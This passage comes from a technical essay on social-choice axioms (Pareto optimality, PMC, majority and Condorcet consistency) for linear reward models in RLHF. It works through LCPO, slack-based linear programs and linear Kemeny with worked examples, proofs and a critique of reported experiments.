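Without the margin of 1, θ = 0 would pass every test by giving all candidates the same reward. The margin's exact size doesn't matter, because if some θ ranks every required pair strictly correctly, multiplying it by a large enough number widens every gap to at least 1.

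A feasibility test can fail even when each required pair is easy to satisfy separately. Micha's *Towards Pluralistic Alignment* gives an example with five candidates, A = (20, 0, 0), B = (0, 20, 0), C = (0, 10, 10), D = (0, 0, 1) and E = (1, 0, 0). Ranking them in alphabetical order requires θ₁ > θ₂ for A over B, θ₂ > θ₃ for B over C, and θ₃ > θ₁ for D over E, and no vector θ satisfies all three.

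LCPO never has to undo a placement. When a candidate passes its test, the θ that allowed it to pass also ranks some candidate next (after a tiny change to θ, if there are ties), so at least one candidate will pass the test for the following position. The tests can all fail only at the first position.

### A run on seven candidates

Ge and colleagues' seven-candidate example, in which the majority ranking is infeasible, is small enough to work through by hand. Write c₁⁺, c₂⁺ and c₃⁺ for the candidates at the positive unit vectors and c₁⁻, c₂⁻ and c₃⁻ for those at the negative ones. The seventh candidate, a*, sits at (1/4, 1/4, 1/4). The voters' vectors are (1, 2ε, ε), (2ε, 1, ε) and (2ε, ε, 1), with 0 < ε < 1/5, which give these rankings:

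| Voter | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 1 | c₁⁺, a*, c₂⁺, c₃⁺, c₃⁻, c₂⁻, c₁⁻ |
| 2 | c₂⁺, a*, c₁⁺, c₃⁺, c₃⁻, c₁⁻, c₂⁻ |
| 3 | c₃⁺, a*, c₁⁺, c₂⁺, c₂⁻, c₁⁻, c₃⁻ |

The Copeland scores are 6 for a*, 5 for c₁⁺, 4 for c₂⁺, 3 for c₃⁺, 2 for c₃⁻, 1 for c₂⁻ and 0 for c₁⁻. All three voters rank a* and the three positive candidates above the three negative ones, so twelve of the 21 pairs are unanimous. A vector θ respects these twelve pairs exactly when θ₁, θ₂ and θ₃ are all positive.

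| Test | Position | Candidate | New condition on θ | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | a* | a* above all the others | Fails |
| 2 | 1 | c₁⁺ | θ₁ is the largest coordinate | Passes |
| 3 | 2 | a* | (θ₁ + θ₂ + θ₃)/4 exceeds θ₂ and θ₃ | Passes |
| 4 | 3 | c₂⁺ | θ₂ exceeds θ₃ | Passes |
| 5 | 4 | c₃⁺ | None | Passes |
| 6 | 5 | c₃⁻ | None | Passes |
| 7 | 6 | c₂⁻ | None | Passes |
| 8 | 7 | c₁⁻ | None | Passes |

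Test 1 fails because no linear reward can put a* first. The vector (8, 1.5, 0.5) passes all the other tests. It gives rewards of 8 to c₁⁺, 2.5 to a*, 1.5 to c₂⁺, 0.5 to c₃⁺, −0.5 to c₃⁻, −1.5 to c₂⁻ and −8 to c₁⁻. The output ranks the candidates in that order, which is the first voter's ranking. It contradicts the majority only on the pair c₁⁺ and a*. Tests 5 to 8 add no conditions because the order of the positive candidates already determines the order of the negative ones. LCPO finds this ranking after eight tests, or seven if the program skips the last one, where only one candidate remains.

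Leximax Copeland without the PO constraints would return the same ranking here. The constraints make a difference on the nine-candidate instance that rules out majority-only rules. There c* has the highest score but cannot come first, and p₁ and p₂ share the next-highest score of 6. Suppose the tie-break favours p₁. In the first profile, leximax Copeland puts p₁ above c*, although all five voters prefer c*. Under LCPO, p₁ cannot come first because c* over p₁ is a required pair, so p₂ does. The second profile has the same majority results, but no voter ranks p₂ first, and LCPO puts p₁ first.

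### Why the axioms hold

Ge and colleagues prove that LCPO satisfies PO, PMC, majority consistency and winner monotonicity. Winner monotonicity means that the first-place candidate stays first when a voter moves it up without reordering the others. Their model assumes that every voter's ranking is feasible, although most of the proofs don't need the full assumption.

The assumption guarantees that LCPO has an output. Every voter's ranking respects all the unanimous pairs by definition. If even one voter's ranking is feasible, that voter's θ, scaled up, satisfies all the unanimous constraints, so at least one candidate passes the test for first place. PO then follows because every test includes all the unanimous pairs.

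To show that LCPO satisfies PMC, suppose the profile has a feasible PMC ranking of m candidates. The top candidate beats all the others and has a Copeland score of m − 1, the next has m − 2, and so on down to 0, so LCPO tries the candidates in this order. The ranking respects the unanimous pairs because a unanimous preference is also a majority preference. Since the ranking is also feasible, each candidate passes its test on the first attempt. This proof uses the feasibility of the PMC ranking, which is part of the axiom, and assumes nothing about the individual voters.

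Majority consistency relies on the assumption that voters' rankings are feasible. If more than half of the voters rank a first, then a beats every other candidate and has a score of m − 1. Every other candidate loses to a and so has a lower score, which means LCPO tries a first. The test succeeds because any voter who ranks a first has a feasible ranking that respects the unanimous pairs. Without the assumption, all of a's supporters might have infeasible rankings, and there might be no θ that ranks a first.

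In the printed proof, candidate a has the highest Copeland score when "at least half" of the voters rank it first. This condition is slightly too weak. If one voter ranks a, b, c and another ranks b, c, a, then half of the voters rank a first, but a ties with both rivals and scores 0, while b scores 1. The axiom requires a majority, so the theorem still holds.

For winner monotonicity, suppose LCPO ranks a first and a voter then moves a up. Three things follow:

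- The Copeland score of a cannot fall, and no other candidate's score can rise. Every candidate that LCPO now tries before a is one that it also tried before a in the original profile, where it failed.
- No unanimous pair disappears. The only pairs at risk would be those with some b unanimously above a, and there were none, because a came first in an output that satisfies PO. Any new unanimous pair has a on top.
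- Additional constraints cannot help the candidates that failed before. They also do not hurt a, because every ranking with a in first place satisfies them.

So a is still the first candidate to pass. The argument works even if the altered ranking is infeasible, as long as the original profile has an output. This matters because moving a candidate up can make a feasible ranking infeasible. In the seven-candidate example, no voter could move a* from second place to first and still have a linear reward.

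A Condorcet winner also has a score of m − 1, so LCPO tries it first. LCPO ranks the winner first whenever some θ does so without reversing a unanimous pair. This guarantee is weaker than Condorcet consistency, which no linear rule can satisfy on every profile. Like Copeland's rule, LCPO also fails separability.

### When the unanimous preferences conflict with the features

Suppose the three candidates lie on a line, with a at 0, b at 1 and c at 2, and one voter ranks them b, a, c while another ranks them b, c, a. Both voters prefer b to a, which requires θ ≥ 1, and b to c, which requires θ ≤ −1. No θ satisfies both conditions, so all three candidates fail the test for first place and LCPO returns nothing. Nasipuri and colleagues point out that this happens whenever no parameter vector separates all the unanimous pairs.

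They also object that nobody can check the assumption about voters without collecting complete rankings. That is true of the assumption as Ge and colleagues state it, but LCPO can produce an output under a weaker condition, which is that some θ satisfies all the unanimous pairs. A developer can check this before doing anything else by solving a single linear program containing only those pairs. If no such θ exists, LCPO provides no second-best ranking and no measure of how serious the conflict is.

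Nasipuri and colleagues note that a linear reward can realise any profile if the features are in general position and there are at most d + 1 candidates, where d is the number of features. LCPO then reduces to ordinary Copeland. For an embedding with 768 features, the limit is 769 candidates. Preference datasets usually have many more candidates, which makes some rankings infeasible.

Having more voters makes conflicts less likely in one respect, because each additional voter can only shorten the list of unanimous pairs. Conflicts are most likely when a few voters agree on many pairs. This is the case when written principles act as voters, so the approach depends heavily on whether a direction in feature space represents each principle.

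### Computational cost

LCPO tries up to m candidates for the first position, up to m − 1 for the second, and so on, so it runs at most m(m + 1)/2 tests. It runs only m tests if every candidate passes on the first attempt. With seven candidates, that means between 7 and 28 tests, and the run above took 8.

Ge and colleagues describe the O(m²) linear programs as relatively small, which is fair with respect to the number of variables. Each program has only d unknowns, the coordinates of θ. The number of constraints is another matter, because every program contains all the unanimous pairs. Consider 2,000 candidates with 768 features, the size of Nasipuri and colleagues' experiment on deliberation data:

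| Quantity | Count |
|---|---|
| Tests, at best | 2,000 |
| Tests, at worst | 2,001,000 |
| Pairs of candidates | 1,999,000 |
| Unanimous constraints per test if voters agree on 5 per cent of pairs | About 100,000 |

At one second per test, the total would be between 33 minutes and 23 days. Each test may take longer. Nasipuri and colleagues needed about 309 seconds to solve one linear program with slack for this number of candidates, although that program has 4,768 variables and different constraints.

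If voters unanimously prefer a to b and b to c, a program can leave out the constraint for a over c, because the constraints for the other two pairs already force a gap of at least 2 between a and c. It can also skip a test when the latest θ already ranks the highest-scoring remaining candidate next. The tests for a single position can run in parallel, but the positions must be filled in order because each test depends on all the earlier placements.

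LCPO fits poorly with how developers train reward models. Gradient training processes comparisons in small batches and can update the features during training. LCPO needs all the candidates at the start, and their features must stay fixed. If the features change, every test has to run again. Hollender and Kraiczy call it a combinatorial approach and focus instead on rules that minimise a loss, because these fit existing training pipelines.

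### What the reward differences mean

LCPO outputs a parameter vector, which can score new responses, unlike a table of free rewards. But the linear programs only search for a vector that satisfies the constraints. They have no objective for choosing among such vectors, and the sizes of the reward differences don't measure how strongly voters prefer one candidate to another.

The seven-candidate run shows how misleading these differences can be. Under (8, 1.5, 0.5), c₁⁺ leads a* by 5.5, the largest gap between neighbours at the top of the ranking. In the Bradley–Terry model, this would mean annotators choose c₁⁺ over a* 99.6 per cent of the time, but two of the three voters prefer a*. The leads of c₃⁺ over c₃⁻ and of c₂⁺ over c₃⁺ are both 1, although the first vote is unanimous and the second is two to one.

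This matters in the next stage of training, which depends on the size of the rewards as well as their order. With β = 1, the factor e^(βr) in that stage would weight c₁⁺ about 245 times as heavily as a*, even though the majority prefers a*.

A developer could choose among the vectors that produce the LCPO ranking by minimising a convex loss over them. This optimisation remains convex because the ranking constraints are linear. Ge and colleagues do not propose this step, and it would not fully solve the problem here. If neighbours in the ranking must differ in reward by at least 1, the smallest possible lead of c₁⁺ over a* is 5.5. Scaling down all the rewards would reduce this lead, but it would also shrink the gaps on unanimous pairs.

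The choice of vector also affects the ranking of new responses. Both (8, 1.5, 0.5) and (20, 1.5, 0.5) produce the same order of the seven candidates. A new response at (0, 2, 0) has a reward of 3 under either vector, while a* has 2.5 under the first and 5.5 under the second. The new response therefore ranks above or below a* depending on which vector the solver finds. The four axioms constrain only the candidates in the profile, so they allow either ranking.

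### Partial comparisons

Ge and colleagues stress that their results are theoretical and that they did not set out to outperform existing RLHF methods. They ran no experiments with LCPO, and Nasipuri and colleagues compared their programs only with Bradley–Terry. LCPO's behavior on real preference data is therefore unknown.

The need for complete rankings is the most obvious obstacle, because each annotator compares only a few pairs. Ge and colleagues reply that LCPO uses only the majority verdicts and the unanimous pairs, which a developer could estimate from a sample of voters. The verdicts still have to cover every pair of candidates, including pairs of responses to different prompts, which annotators normally don't compare. If the developer leaves those pairs out, PMC can fail no matter how many votes the developer collects on the remaining pairs.

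Suppose one prompt has responses x₁ at (2, 0) and x₂ at (0, 0), and another has y₁ at (0, 2) and y₂ at (1, 1). Two voters have the vector (1, 2), which ranks the four candidates y₁, y₂, x₁, x₂. A third voter has (2, 1), which ranks them x₁, y₂, y₁, x₂. Given the verdicts on all six pairs of candidates, LCPO returns the ranking of the first two voters, as PMC requires.

Now suppose the voters compare responses only within each prompt. They all prefer x₁ to x₂, and two of the three prefer y₁ to y₂. Both x₁ and y₁ now have a Copeland score of 1. If the tie-break favours x₁, LCPO puts it first, which requires θ₁ > θ₂ and therefore forces y₂ above y₁. An arbitrary choice between responses to different prompts has then overridden the majority preference on the second prompt, even though the vector (1, 2) agrees with the majority on both prompts.

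Sampling also weakens the guarantee that LCPO has an output. The proof relies on a voter whose ranking respects every unanimous pair. If different people judge different pairs, there may be no such voter, and the pairs that look unanimous in the sample can contradict one another.

Ge and colleagues also suggest fitting a separate θ to each voter's comparisons and using it to fill in the rest of that voter's ranking, including the missing comparisons across prompts. Every voter's ranking is then feasible by construction, so LCPO always returns an answer. But the axioms now apply to the inferred rankings, which can differ from the voters' actual preferences. If the fitted vectors reverse a pair on which all the voters agree, LCPO will treat the reversed preference as unanimous and enforce it.

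## Linear programs that impose the axioms with slack

When no linear reward can satisfy all the unanimous preferences, LCPO returns nothing. Nasipuri and colleagues give up strict linearity instead. In their model, the reward of a candidate c is

r(c) = ⟨θ, x_c⟩ + ε_c,

where ε_c is the candidate's slack, a positive or negative correction that applies to c alone. Slack makes every ranking possible. With a, b and c at 0, 1 and 2 on a line, for instance, θ = 1 and a slack of 1.1 on b put b first, with rewards of 0, 2.1 and 2. The aim is to satisfy the axioms with as little slack as possible. The total that remains is meant to measure how far the profile is from anything the features can express.

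### The basic program

The first program, LP1, minimises the total slack Σ|ε_c| subject to

- r(a) − r(b) ≥ η for every required pair (a, b), where η > 0 is a fixed margin;
- −1 ≤ θ_j ≤ 1 for every coordinate of θ.

The linear program handles the absolute values with one extra variable per candidate, which must be at least ε_c and at least −ε_c. With m candidates and d features, the program has d + 2m variables.

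LP1 chooses the required pairs from a graph with an arrow from a to b whenever a majority prefers a to b. It always requires the unanimous pairs, and it requires all the other majority pairs if the arrows form no cycle and none of them otherwise. This matches a stricter version of PMC than the one Ge and colleagues use. In the stricter version, the output must agree with every majority verdict whenever the arrows form no cycle, even if some pairs are tied or no linear reward could agree with every verdict.

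A single cycle anywhere therefore removes every majority constraint that isn't unanimous. In the earlier example, three voters rank d, a, b, c; d, b, c, a; and c, a, b, d. The Condorcet winner is d, and the other three form a cycle. No pair is unanimous, so LP1 has no required pairs and any θ that needs no slack is optimal. If a, b, c and d lie on a line at 0, 1, 2 and 1.5, no such θ ranks d first, so LP1 fails Condorcet consistency.

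### What the margin and the box do

As in LCPO, the margin η rules out the solution θ = 0 with no slack. Its size matters here, unlike in LCPO, because θ must lie in a box.

Nasipuri and colleagues say they need the box because otherwise one could scale θ up until the slack vanished. Without the box, the total slack would be zero exactly when some linear reward ranks every required pair correctly, and in that case zero is arguably the right answer. When no linear reward does so, scaling θ up also widens the gaps on the pairs it ranks wrongly.

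With the box, the program can need slack even when a linear reward can produce the voters' rankings. For example, a single voter might rank a, c, b, with a at (1, 0), b at (0, 0) and c at (−0.1, 0.1). A linear reward can produce this ranking, but c and b are very close together. Within the box, the smaller of the two reward gaps between neighbours in the ranking is therefore at most 1/12, which it reaches at θ = (1/6, 1). If η is at most 1/12, LP1 needs no slack. If η = 1, the best θ is (1, 1), which gives b and c equal linear rewards, and the program needs a total slack of 1 to separate them. The box is a budget of the kind that Hollender and Kraiczy describe for the length of θ, and a large η requires larger gaps than the box allows.

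Nasipuri and colleagues prove the general version. Let κ be the largest margin that a linear reward inside the box can achieve on all required pairs at once. When κ is positive, the optimal slack is zero if and only if η ≤ κ. Positive slack therefore doesn't prove that the preferences conflict with the features, because η may be too large.

### Removing cycles

LP2 keeps as many majority constraints as it can when there is a cycle. It counts how many rivals beat each candidate by majority, sorts the candidates from fewest defeats to most, and drops every majority pair whose loser comes before its winner in this order. The remaining pairs can't form a cycle, because the winner always comes before the loser. LP2 then solves the same program as LP1, but requires only these pairs.

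In the example with d, the defeats are 0 for d and 2 for each of the others. If the tie-break gives the order d, a, b, c, LP2 drops only the verdict for c over a. With η = 1, the optimal solution is θ = −1 with a slack of 2.5 on d, which puts d first.

In *Ordering by weighted number of wins gives a good ranking*, Coppersmith, Fleischer and Rudra proved that sorting by defeats drops at most five times as many pairs as necessary. They also constructed examples that come arbitrarily close to this factor of five under any tie-breaking rule. Their guarantee assumes that every pair has a winner, which is true when an odd number of voters submit complete rankings.

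With ties, sorting by defeats can drop a pair even though there is no cycle at all. Suppose four voters rank four candidates as follows:

- c, d, a, b
- a, b, d, c
- b, c, d, a
- d, c, a, b

Candidate c beats a, d beats a, and a beats b, each by three votes to one. The other three pairs are tied. Candidates c and d have no defeats, b has one and a has two, so the method places b before a and drops the verdict for a over b. The ranking c, d, a, b agrees with all three verdicts, so there was no reason to drop any.

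In the appendix, Nasipuri and colleagues avoid this problem by applying the sort only when the majority graph has a cycle, so their proof is sound. But in their account of the running time, they mention only sorting and deleting, and code written from it would violate their version of PMC on this profile. (PMC as Ge and colleagues define it imposes nothing here, because no strict ranking can match a tie.) Even with the cycle check, the sort still runs and loses the pair if the same four candidates belong to a larger profile with a cycle elsewhere. A developer could prevent this by sorting only within groups of candidates that cycles connect and keeping every verdict between groups.

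### Why LP2 satisfies the axioms

The constraints enforce every required pair, so the proof only has to show that the right pairs are on the list.

For PO, suppose every voter prefers a to b. Then every candidate that beats a also beats b, by the argument used for Copeland RLHF, with defeats in place of wins. Since a beats b too, b has more defeats than a, so b comes later in the order and the pair stays on the list.

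For PMC, if the majority graph has no cycle, LP2 drops nothing and enforces every majority verdict.

A Condorcet winner has no defeats and every other candidate has at least one, so the winner comes first in the order. All its victories therefore stay on the list, and its reward exceeds every other by at least η, which gives Condorcet consistency. Majority consistency follows, because a candidate that more than half of the voters rank first is a Condorcet winner.

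This last proof depends on counting majority defeats. Coppersmith and colleagues also analyse a weighted version of the sort, which adds up the share of voters against each candidate, and note that it is Borda's method. Borda can rank another candidate above a Condorcet winner, and LP2 would then drop one of the winner's victories.

The guarantee does not need LCPO's assumption that voters' rankings are feasible, which is a real gain. But the argument for PO still relies on each voter having a consistent ranking of all the candidates, although Nasipuri and colleagues describe the guarantee as free of assumptions about the voters and about how developers collect comparisons. Suppose three people label one pair each, and the labels are a over b, b over c and c over a. Every pair is then unanimous among those who judged it. Adding up the three constraints gives 0 ≥ 3η, so no reward satisfies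 them, with or without slack.

### How much slack the axioms can require

LP2 never needs more than η⌊m²/4⌋ of total slack, because a solution that ignores the features uses exactly that much. In this solution, θ = 0, the candidates are in an order that respects all the required pairs, and slack alone spaces their rewards η apart, centred on zero. With four candidates, the slacks are 1.5η, 0.5η, −0.5η and −1.5η, which add up to 4η in absolute value.

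The bound is nearly tight. Nasipuri and colleagues let all voters submit the same ranking and place the candidates so close together that no θ in the box produces a gap of more than η/2. Slack must then supply at least half of every margin, so the total is at least half of the bound. In some of these instances, a linear reward would produce the voters' ranking if θ could be longer, so the lower bound depends more on the size of η relative to the distances between candidates than on any conflict between preferences and features.

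The amount of slack also depends on the scale of θ and η. Multiplying θ, every ε_c and η by 1/10 gives a solution to the program with the smaller margin, with one tenth of the slack. So it is not very informative that total slack stays bounded as m grows, provided η is at most of order 1/m². Judging whether a total such as 0.002 is small requires comparing it with the total slack the axioms would require at θ = 0 with the same margin.

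### A certificate of conflict

A more direct test shows whether any linear reward can rank all the required pairs correctly, whatever η is. No such reward exists exactly when there are weights μ_ab ≥ 0 on the required pairs, not all zero, for which

Σ μ_ab (x_a − x_b) = 0.

One direction is easy to check. If some θ gave every winner a higher reward than its loser, θ's inner product with the left side would be positive, which is impossible because the left side is zero. The other direction is Gordan's theorem, a standard result on linear inequalities. Nasipuri and colleagues interpret the weights as a flow along the arrows of the majority graph. Multiplying each candidate's features by its net flow and summing over the candidates gives zero.

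In the profile on which LCPO returned nothing, a, b and c lie at 0, 1 and 2, and both voters prefer b to a and b to c. The differences b − a and b − c are 1 and −1, so they cancel when weighted equally. The weights show which preferences conflict. A developer can find the weights by solving one linear program, and might then add features that separate the candidates involved.

### Penalising errors of the linear part

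New responses have no slack, so what matters for scoring them is how θ ranks candidates on its own. LP2 doesn't optimise this, as Nasipuri and colleagues show with four candidates on a line, c₁ at −3, c₂ at −2, c₃ at −1 and c₄ at 60. A single voter ranks them c₃, c₂, c₄, c₁, so all six pairs are unanimous. With η = 1, three values of θ are of interest:

| θ | Ranking by the linear part | Pairs reversed | Least total slack |
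|---|---|---|---|
| −1/62 | c₁, c₂, c₃, c₄ | 4 | 3.03 |
| 1/63 | c₄, c₃, c₂, c₁ | 2 | 4.95 |
| 1 | c₄, c₃, c₂, c₁ | 2 | 64 |

LP2 chooses θ = −1/62. The voter ranks c₄ below c₂ even though c₄'s feature is 62 higher, and a slightly negative θ satisfies this preference without slack. It also reverses the order of c₁, c₂ and c₃, but these are close together, so the reversals need little slack.

To count errors directly, Nasipuri and colleagues add a variable u_ab for each required pair. It equals 1 if the linear part alone puts a less than η ahead of b, and 0 otherwise. The objective becomes Σ|ε_c| + λΣu_ab, which makes the problem an integer program. The number of errors never rises as λ increases, and it reaches its minimum once λ exceeds (η + Δ√d)⌊m²/4⌋, where Δ is the largest distance between the two members of a required pair. The Kemeny rule uses a similar count, but it compares the output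 with individual votes instead of majority verdicts. On the four candidates, the integer program switches to θ = 1 and two reversals when λ passes about 30.5.

Integer programs of realistic size are too slow to solve, so LP3 replaces the count with the size of the shortfall. Its objective is

Σ|ε_c| + λ Σ max(0, η − ⟨θ, x_a − x_b⟩).

LP3 has the same required pairs as LP2, so its reward with slack satisfies the same axioms. Its slack can be larger, up to η⌊m²/4⌋ + ληN for N required pairs, but never more than (η + Δ√d)⌊m²/4⌋.

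Nasipuri and colleagues report that LP3 with λ = 30 solves the four-candidate problem, with θ = 0.0158, a slack of 4.95 and two reversals. But LP3 as they define it gives θ = −1/62, with four reversals, for every λ, because that value minimises both the slack and the total shortfall. The shortfalls on the six pairs add up to about 5.10 at θ = −1/62 and 6.89 at θ = 1/63. The reported numbers fit a penalty on only the three pairs of candidates adjacent in the voter's ranking. With that penalty, −1/62 and 1/63 tie at exactly λ = 30.

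If the list contains c₃ over c₂ and c₂ over c₄, those pairs imply c₃ over c₄. A developer can omit such implied pairs from LP2 without changing the result, but omitting them from LP3 changes the penalty and can reverse the direction of θ.

The example also shows that when a shortfall replaces a count, one pair that is wrong by 62 outweighs several that are wrong by 1. This weakness of convex losses causes the original Pareto failure, and the penalty in LP3 is a convex loss. Apart from a factor of η and a change of scale, it is the hinge version of the majority loss, applied to the required pairs. As λ grows, LP3 approaches ordinary training on majority verdicts with a cap on θ.

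### What the linear part guarantees

The linear part of LP2 or LP3 can violate PO whatever the value of λ. The majority verdicts alone determine the required pairs, even though both programs appear to use the list of unanimous pairs, because every unanimous pair is also a majority pair and the sort never drops one. With ties broken in a fixed way, θ is then the output of a majority-only rule, and Ge and colleagues proved that every such rule with linear rewards fails PO on some profile. The theorem doesn't apply to the reward with slack, but only because that reward isn't linear. The same reasoning applies to the integer program.

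So the axioms hold only for the candidates in the profile, each of which has its own slack. Like the free rewards of Copeland RLHF, the slacks don't extend to new responses, which are scored by ⟨θ, x⟩ alone.

Nasipuri and colleagues' claim that a developer loses nothing by using LP2 on profiles where LCPO works is true of the reward with slack, but not of the linear part. In the seven-candidate example that LCPO solved in eight tests, LP2 with η = 0.4 returns θ = (1, 0.6, 0.2) and a slack of 0.95 on the Condorcet winner a*. The linear part gives c₁⁺ a reward of 1, c₂⁺ 0.6, a* 0.45 and c₃⁺ 0.2. Adding the slack raises a* to 1.4 and puts it first, as Condorcet consistency requires. Without slack, a* comes third and the ranking contradicts two majority verdicts, whereas LCPO's linear reward contradicts only one. LP3 doesn't help, because this θ also minimises the total shortfall.

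| | LCPO | LP2 and LP3 |
|---|---|---|
| Condition for an output | Some θ satisfies all unanimous pairs | Unanimous pairs contain no cycle |
| PO for the linear reward | Guaranteed | Can fail |
| Condorcet winner first | When the features and PO allow it | Always with slack, not always without |
| Linear programs to solve | Up to m(m + 1)/2, with d variables each | One, with at least d + 2m variables |
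| When preferences and features conflict | No output | An output and a total slack |

The programs do have an advantage when annotators compare responses only within a prompt, because LP2 imposes only the verdicts it receives. In the earlier example with two prompts, where a tie-break made LCPO override a majority, the required pairs are x₁ over x₂ and y₁ over y₂, and θ = (1/2, 1) satisfies both without slack for any η up to 1/2.

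### Experiments on synthetic rankings

Nasipuri and colleagues compared the linear parts of LP2 and LP3 with a linear Bradley–Terry fit by counting how many required pairs each θ reversed. They set η = 10⁻⁵ and, in the main comparison, λ = 10. For the synthetic data, they drew random features, ranked the candidates with a random linear reward, and drew each voter's ranking from a Mallows model centered on this reference ranking. The model makes a ranking less likely the more of the reference's pairs it reverses. Its dispersion parameter runs from 0, where every voter's ranking matches the reference, to 1, where the rankings are random.

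With 11 voters, 50 candidates and 25 features, LP3 reversed the fewest pairs at every level of dispersion, and LP2 used the least slack. Bradley–Terry reversed substantially more pairs, and the gap grew with dispersion. Some of this gap comes from the measure, which counts a narrow majority as much as a unanimous one. LP2 and LP3 do the same, whereas Bradley–Terry gives more weight to lopsided votes. With three voters, six candidates and five features, LP2 and LP3 reversed no pairs, as expected, since five features are enough to produce any ranking of six candidates in general position.

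Another test varied λ from 0 to 200. As λ increased, the total shortfall fell steadily, but the number of reversed pairs didn't always fall. The theorem on λ covers the number of errors in the integer program, and LP3 minimises a different quantity.

### The deliberation data

The real preferences are the rankings behind the Bradley–Terry reversal rates quoted earlier, in which groups of five people ranked four statements. They come from *Habermas Machine Deliberation*, a dataset of 2,710 such votes in PrefLib, a public library of voting data. Google DeepMind collected them for the study *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024), in which an AI mediator wrote statements meant to express a group's common ground on a social or political issue.

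In each trial, Nasipuri and colleagues sampled 500 questions and took the 768 features from a pretrained text-embedding model. They paired statements only within the same question, so the 2,000 statements gave at most 3,000 pairs. The table gives the average results.

| | LP2 | LP3 | Linear Bradley–Terry |
|---|---|---|---|
| All required pairs reversed | 1.59% | 1.39% | 17.51% |
| Unanimous pairs reversed | 0.65% | 0.44% | 2.24% |
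| Other majority pairs reversed | 1.91% | 1.72% | 22.71% |
| Total slack | 0.00207 | 0.00249 | – |
| Time in seconds | 309 | 722 | 2,979 |

LP3 reversed about 40 pairs and Bradley–Terry about 500. About a quarter of the pairs were unanimous, so LP3 had roughly 3 Pareto violations and Bradley–Terry roughly 17.

These figures describe the statements used for fitting. Neither the main text nor the appendix reports a test on held-out questions, although the linear part is useful only for responses outside the data. With 768 adjustable parameters and at most 3,000 comparisons, a good fit may say little about new statements. The appendix gives some reason for concern. Nasipuri and colleagues repeated the experiment with fewer features, using principal component analysis to keep the directions along which the embeddings vary most:

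| Features | All pairs reversed, LP3 | All pairs reversed, Bradley–Terry | Unanimous pairs reversed, LP3 | Unanimous pairs reversed, Bradley–Terry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 23.48% | 25.71% | 9.26% | 8.34% |
| 250 | 20.60% | 23.91% | 8.04% | 6.29% |
| 500 | 13.31% | 20.50% | 5.07% | 3.34% |
| 768 | 1.39% | 17.51% | 0.44% | 2.24% |

Most of LP3's success depends on the last 268 features, which are the directions along which the statements differ least. These features could contain what the participants cared about, but it seems more likely that they give the program enough freedom to memorise the rankings. A held-out test would show which explanation is right.

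With fewer features, LP3 also loses its advantage on unanimous pairs. In five of the appendix's eight reduced settings (four with 100 questions and four with 500), Bradley–Terry reversed fewer unanimous pairs than LP3. This is expected, because Bradley–Terry treats a five-to-none vote as stronger evidence than a three-to-two vote, while LP3 receives the same verdict for both. When the features can't satisfy every verdict, LP3 therefore doesn't favor unanimous verdicts over narrow ones. A developer who cares mainly about PO could give unanimous pairs a larger penalty, and the rule would then no longer depend only on majority verdicts.

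Ignoring the features, by setting θ = 0, would require slack of at most 4η per question, or 0.02 for 500 questions. LP2 used about 10 per cent of that with 768 features, 39 per cent with 500 and 63 per cent with 150. With 150 features, then, LP2 satisfies the axioms mostly through corrections for individual statements.

The Bradley–Terry baseline was weaker than it could have been, because Nasipuri and colleagues confined its θ to the same box and stopped the optimiser after at most 100 iterations. The box restricts the baseline much more than the programs. The programs need reward gaps of only 0.00001, which a short θ can provide, whereas the logistic loss favours gaps tens of thousands of times larger. They also didn't test the majority loss or LCPO. Since LP3 is close to a majority loss, the experiment can't show how much of the improvement comes from slack and how much from replacing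 votes with verdicts.

The run times also need careful interpretation. Bradley–Terry took longest because the researchers fitted it with a general-purpose method for constrained problems, which becomes slow with hundreds of parameters. Developers normally use gradient descent, which handles far larger models. The linear programs also ran faster because the data were sparse. Comparing the 2,000 statements across all questions would produce almost two million pairs instead of 3,000. Solving one linear program still takes much less computation than LCPO, which would need at least 2,000 of them for this many candidates. But both methods need all the candidates and fixed features from the start.

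## Losses that count disagreements

In the programs with slack, one pair that was wrong by 62 could outweigh several that were wrong by 1. A rule that counts errors and ignores their size doesn't have this weakness. Ge and colleagues define such a rule for individual votes and call it linear Kemeny. It chooses θ to minimise

D(θ) = Σ n(a≻b) · 1[r(b) > r(a)],

which is the number of voter comparisons that θ reverses. Taken literally, the formula makes θ = 0 optimal, because a vector that ties all the candidates reverses nothing. The rule therefore has to consider only vectors that produce strict rankings.

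D has the same form as the ordinary loss, with ℓ equal to 1 when the loser has the higher reward and 0 otherwise. This step function is not convex, so the theorem on convex losses doesn't cover it. Multiplying θ by a positive number leaves D unchanged, so capping the length of θ doesn't change the lowest achievable D.

Linear Kemeny satisfies PMC. For any two candidates a and b, a ranking contradicts either the votes for a over b or the votes for b over a. A PMC ranking contradicts the smaller group of votes on every pair, and any other ranking contradicts the larger group on at least one pair, so the PMC ranking is the only minimiser if it is feasible. In the six-candidate instance, linear Kemeny returns the majority's ranking and puts c′ above c, as all the voters do.

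### How a unanimous preference is outvoted

Ge and colleagues show that linear Kemeny fails Pareto optimality (PO), using an example with twenty candidates, seven features and six voters. The candidates form seven blocks. Every voter ranks the blocks in the same order because the feature values differ greatly in size, so only the order within blocks varies between voters.

The first block contains candidates 1 and 2, and 1 ranks above 2 exactly when θ₁ > θ₂. Each of the other six blocks contains three candidates, with one halfway between the other two. The order within each of these blocks depends on a single comparison between parameters, and reversing it reverses all three pairs. The six comparisons are θ₂ > θ₃, θ₃ > θ₄ and so on up to θ₆ > θ₇, then θ₇ > θ₁. Together with θ₁ > θ₂ they form a cycle, so every θ violates at least one of the seven.

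All six voters satisfy θ₁ > θ₂. Each voter violates exactly one of the other comparisons, a different one for each voter, so every three-candidate block has five voters on one side and one on the other. Ge and colleagues leave the final count to the reader:

| Ranking | Votes reversed on 1 and 2 | Votes reversed in the other blocks | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 above 1, every other block in its majority order | 6 | 6 × 3 × 1 = 18 | 24 |
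| 1 above 2, one other block against its majority | 0 | 5 × 3 × 1 + 3 × 5 = 30 | 30 |

The vector (1, 7, 6, 5, 4, 3, 2) produces the ranking with 24 reversals. Linear Kemeny therefore puts candidate 2 first, although all six voters put candidate 1 first. This violates majority consistency as well as PO.

A comparison can dominate a convex fit because it is long or because it is repeated, and counting disagreements removes only the effect of length. Here, each midpoint candidate makes one comparison between parameters count three times, which is enough to outweigh a unanimous vote on a single pair. Constraining linear Kemeny to agree with the unanimous pairs would restore PO but sacrifice separability.

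### Why exact counting is hard

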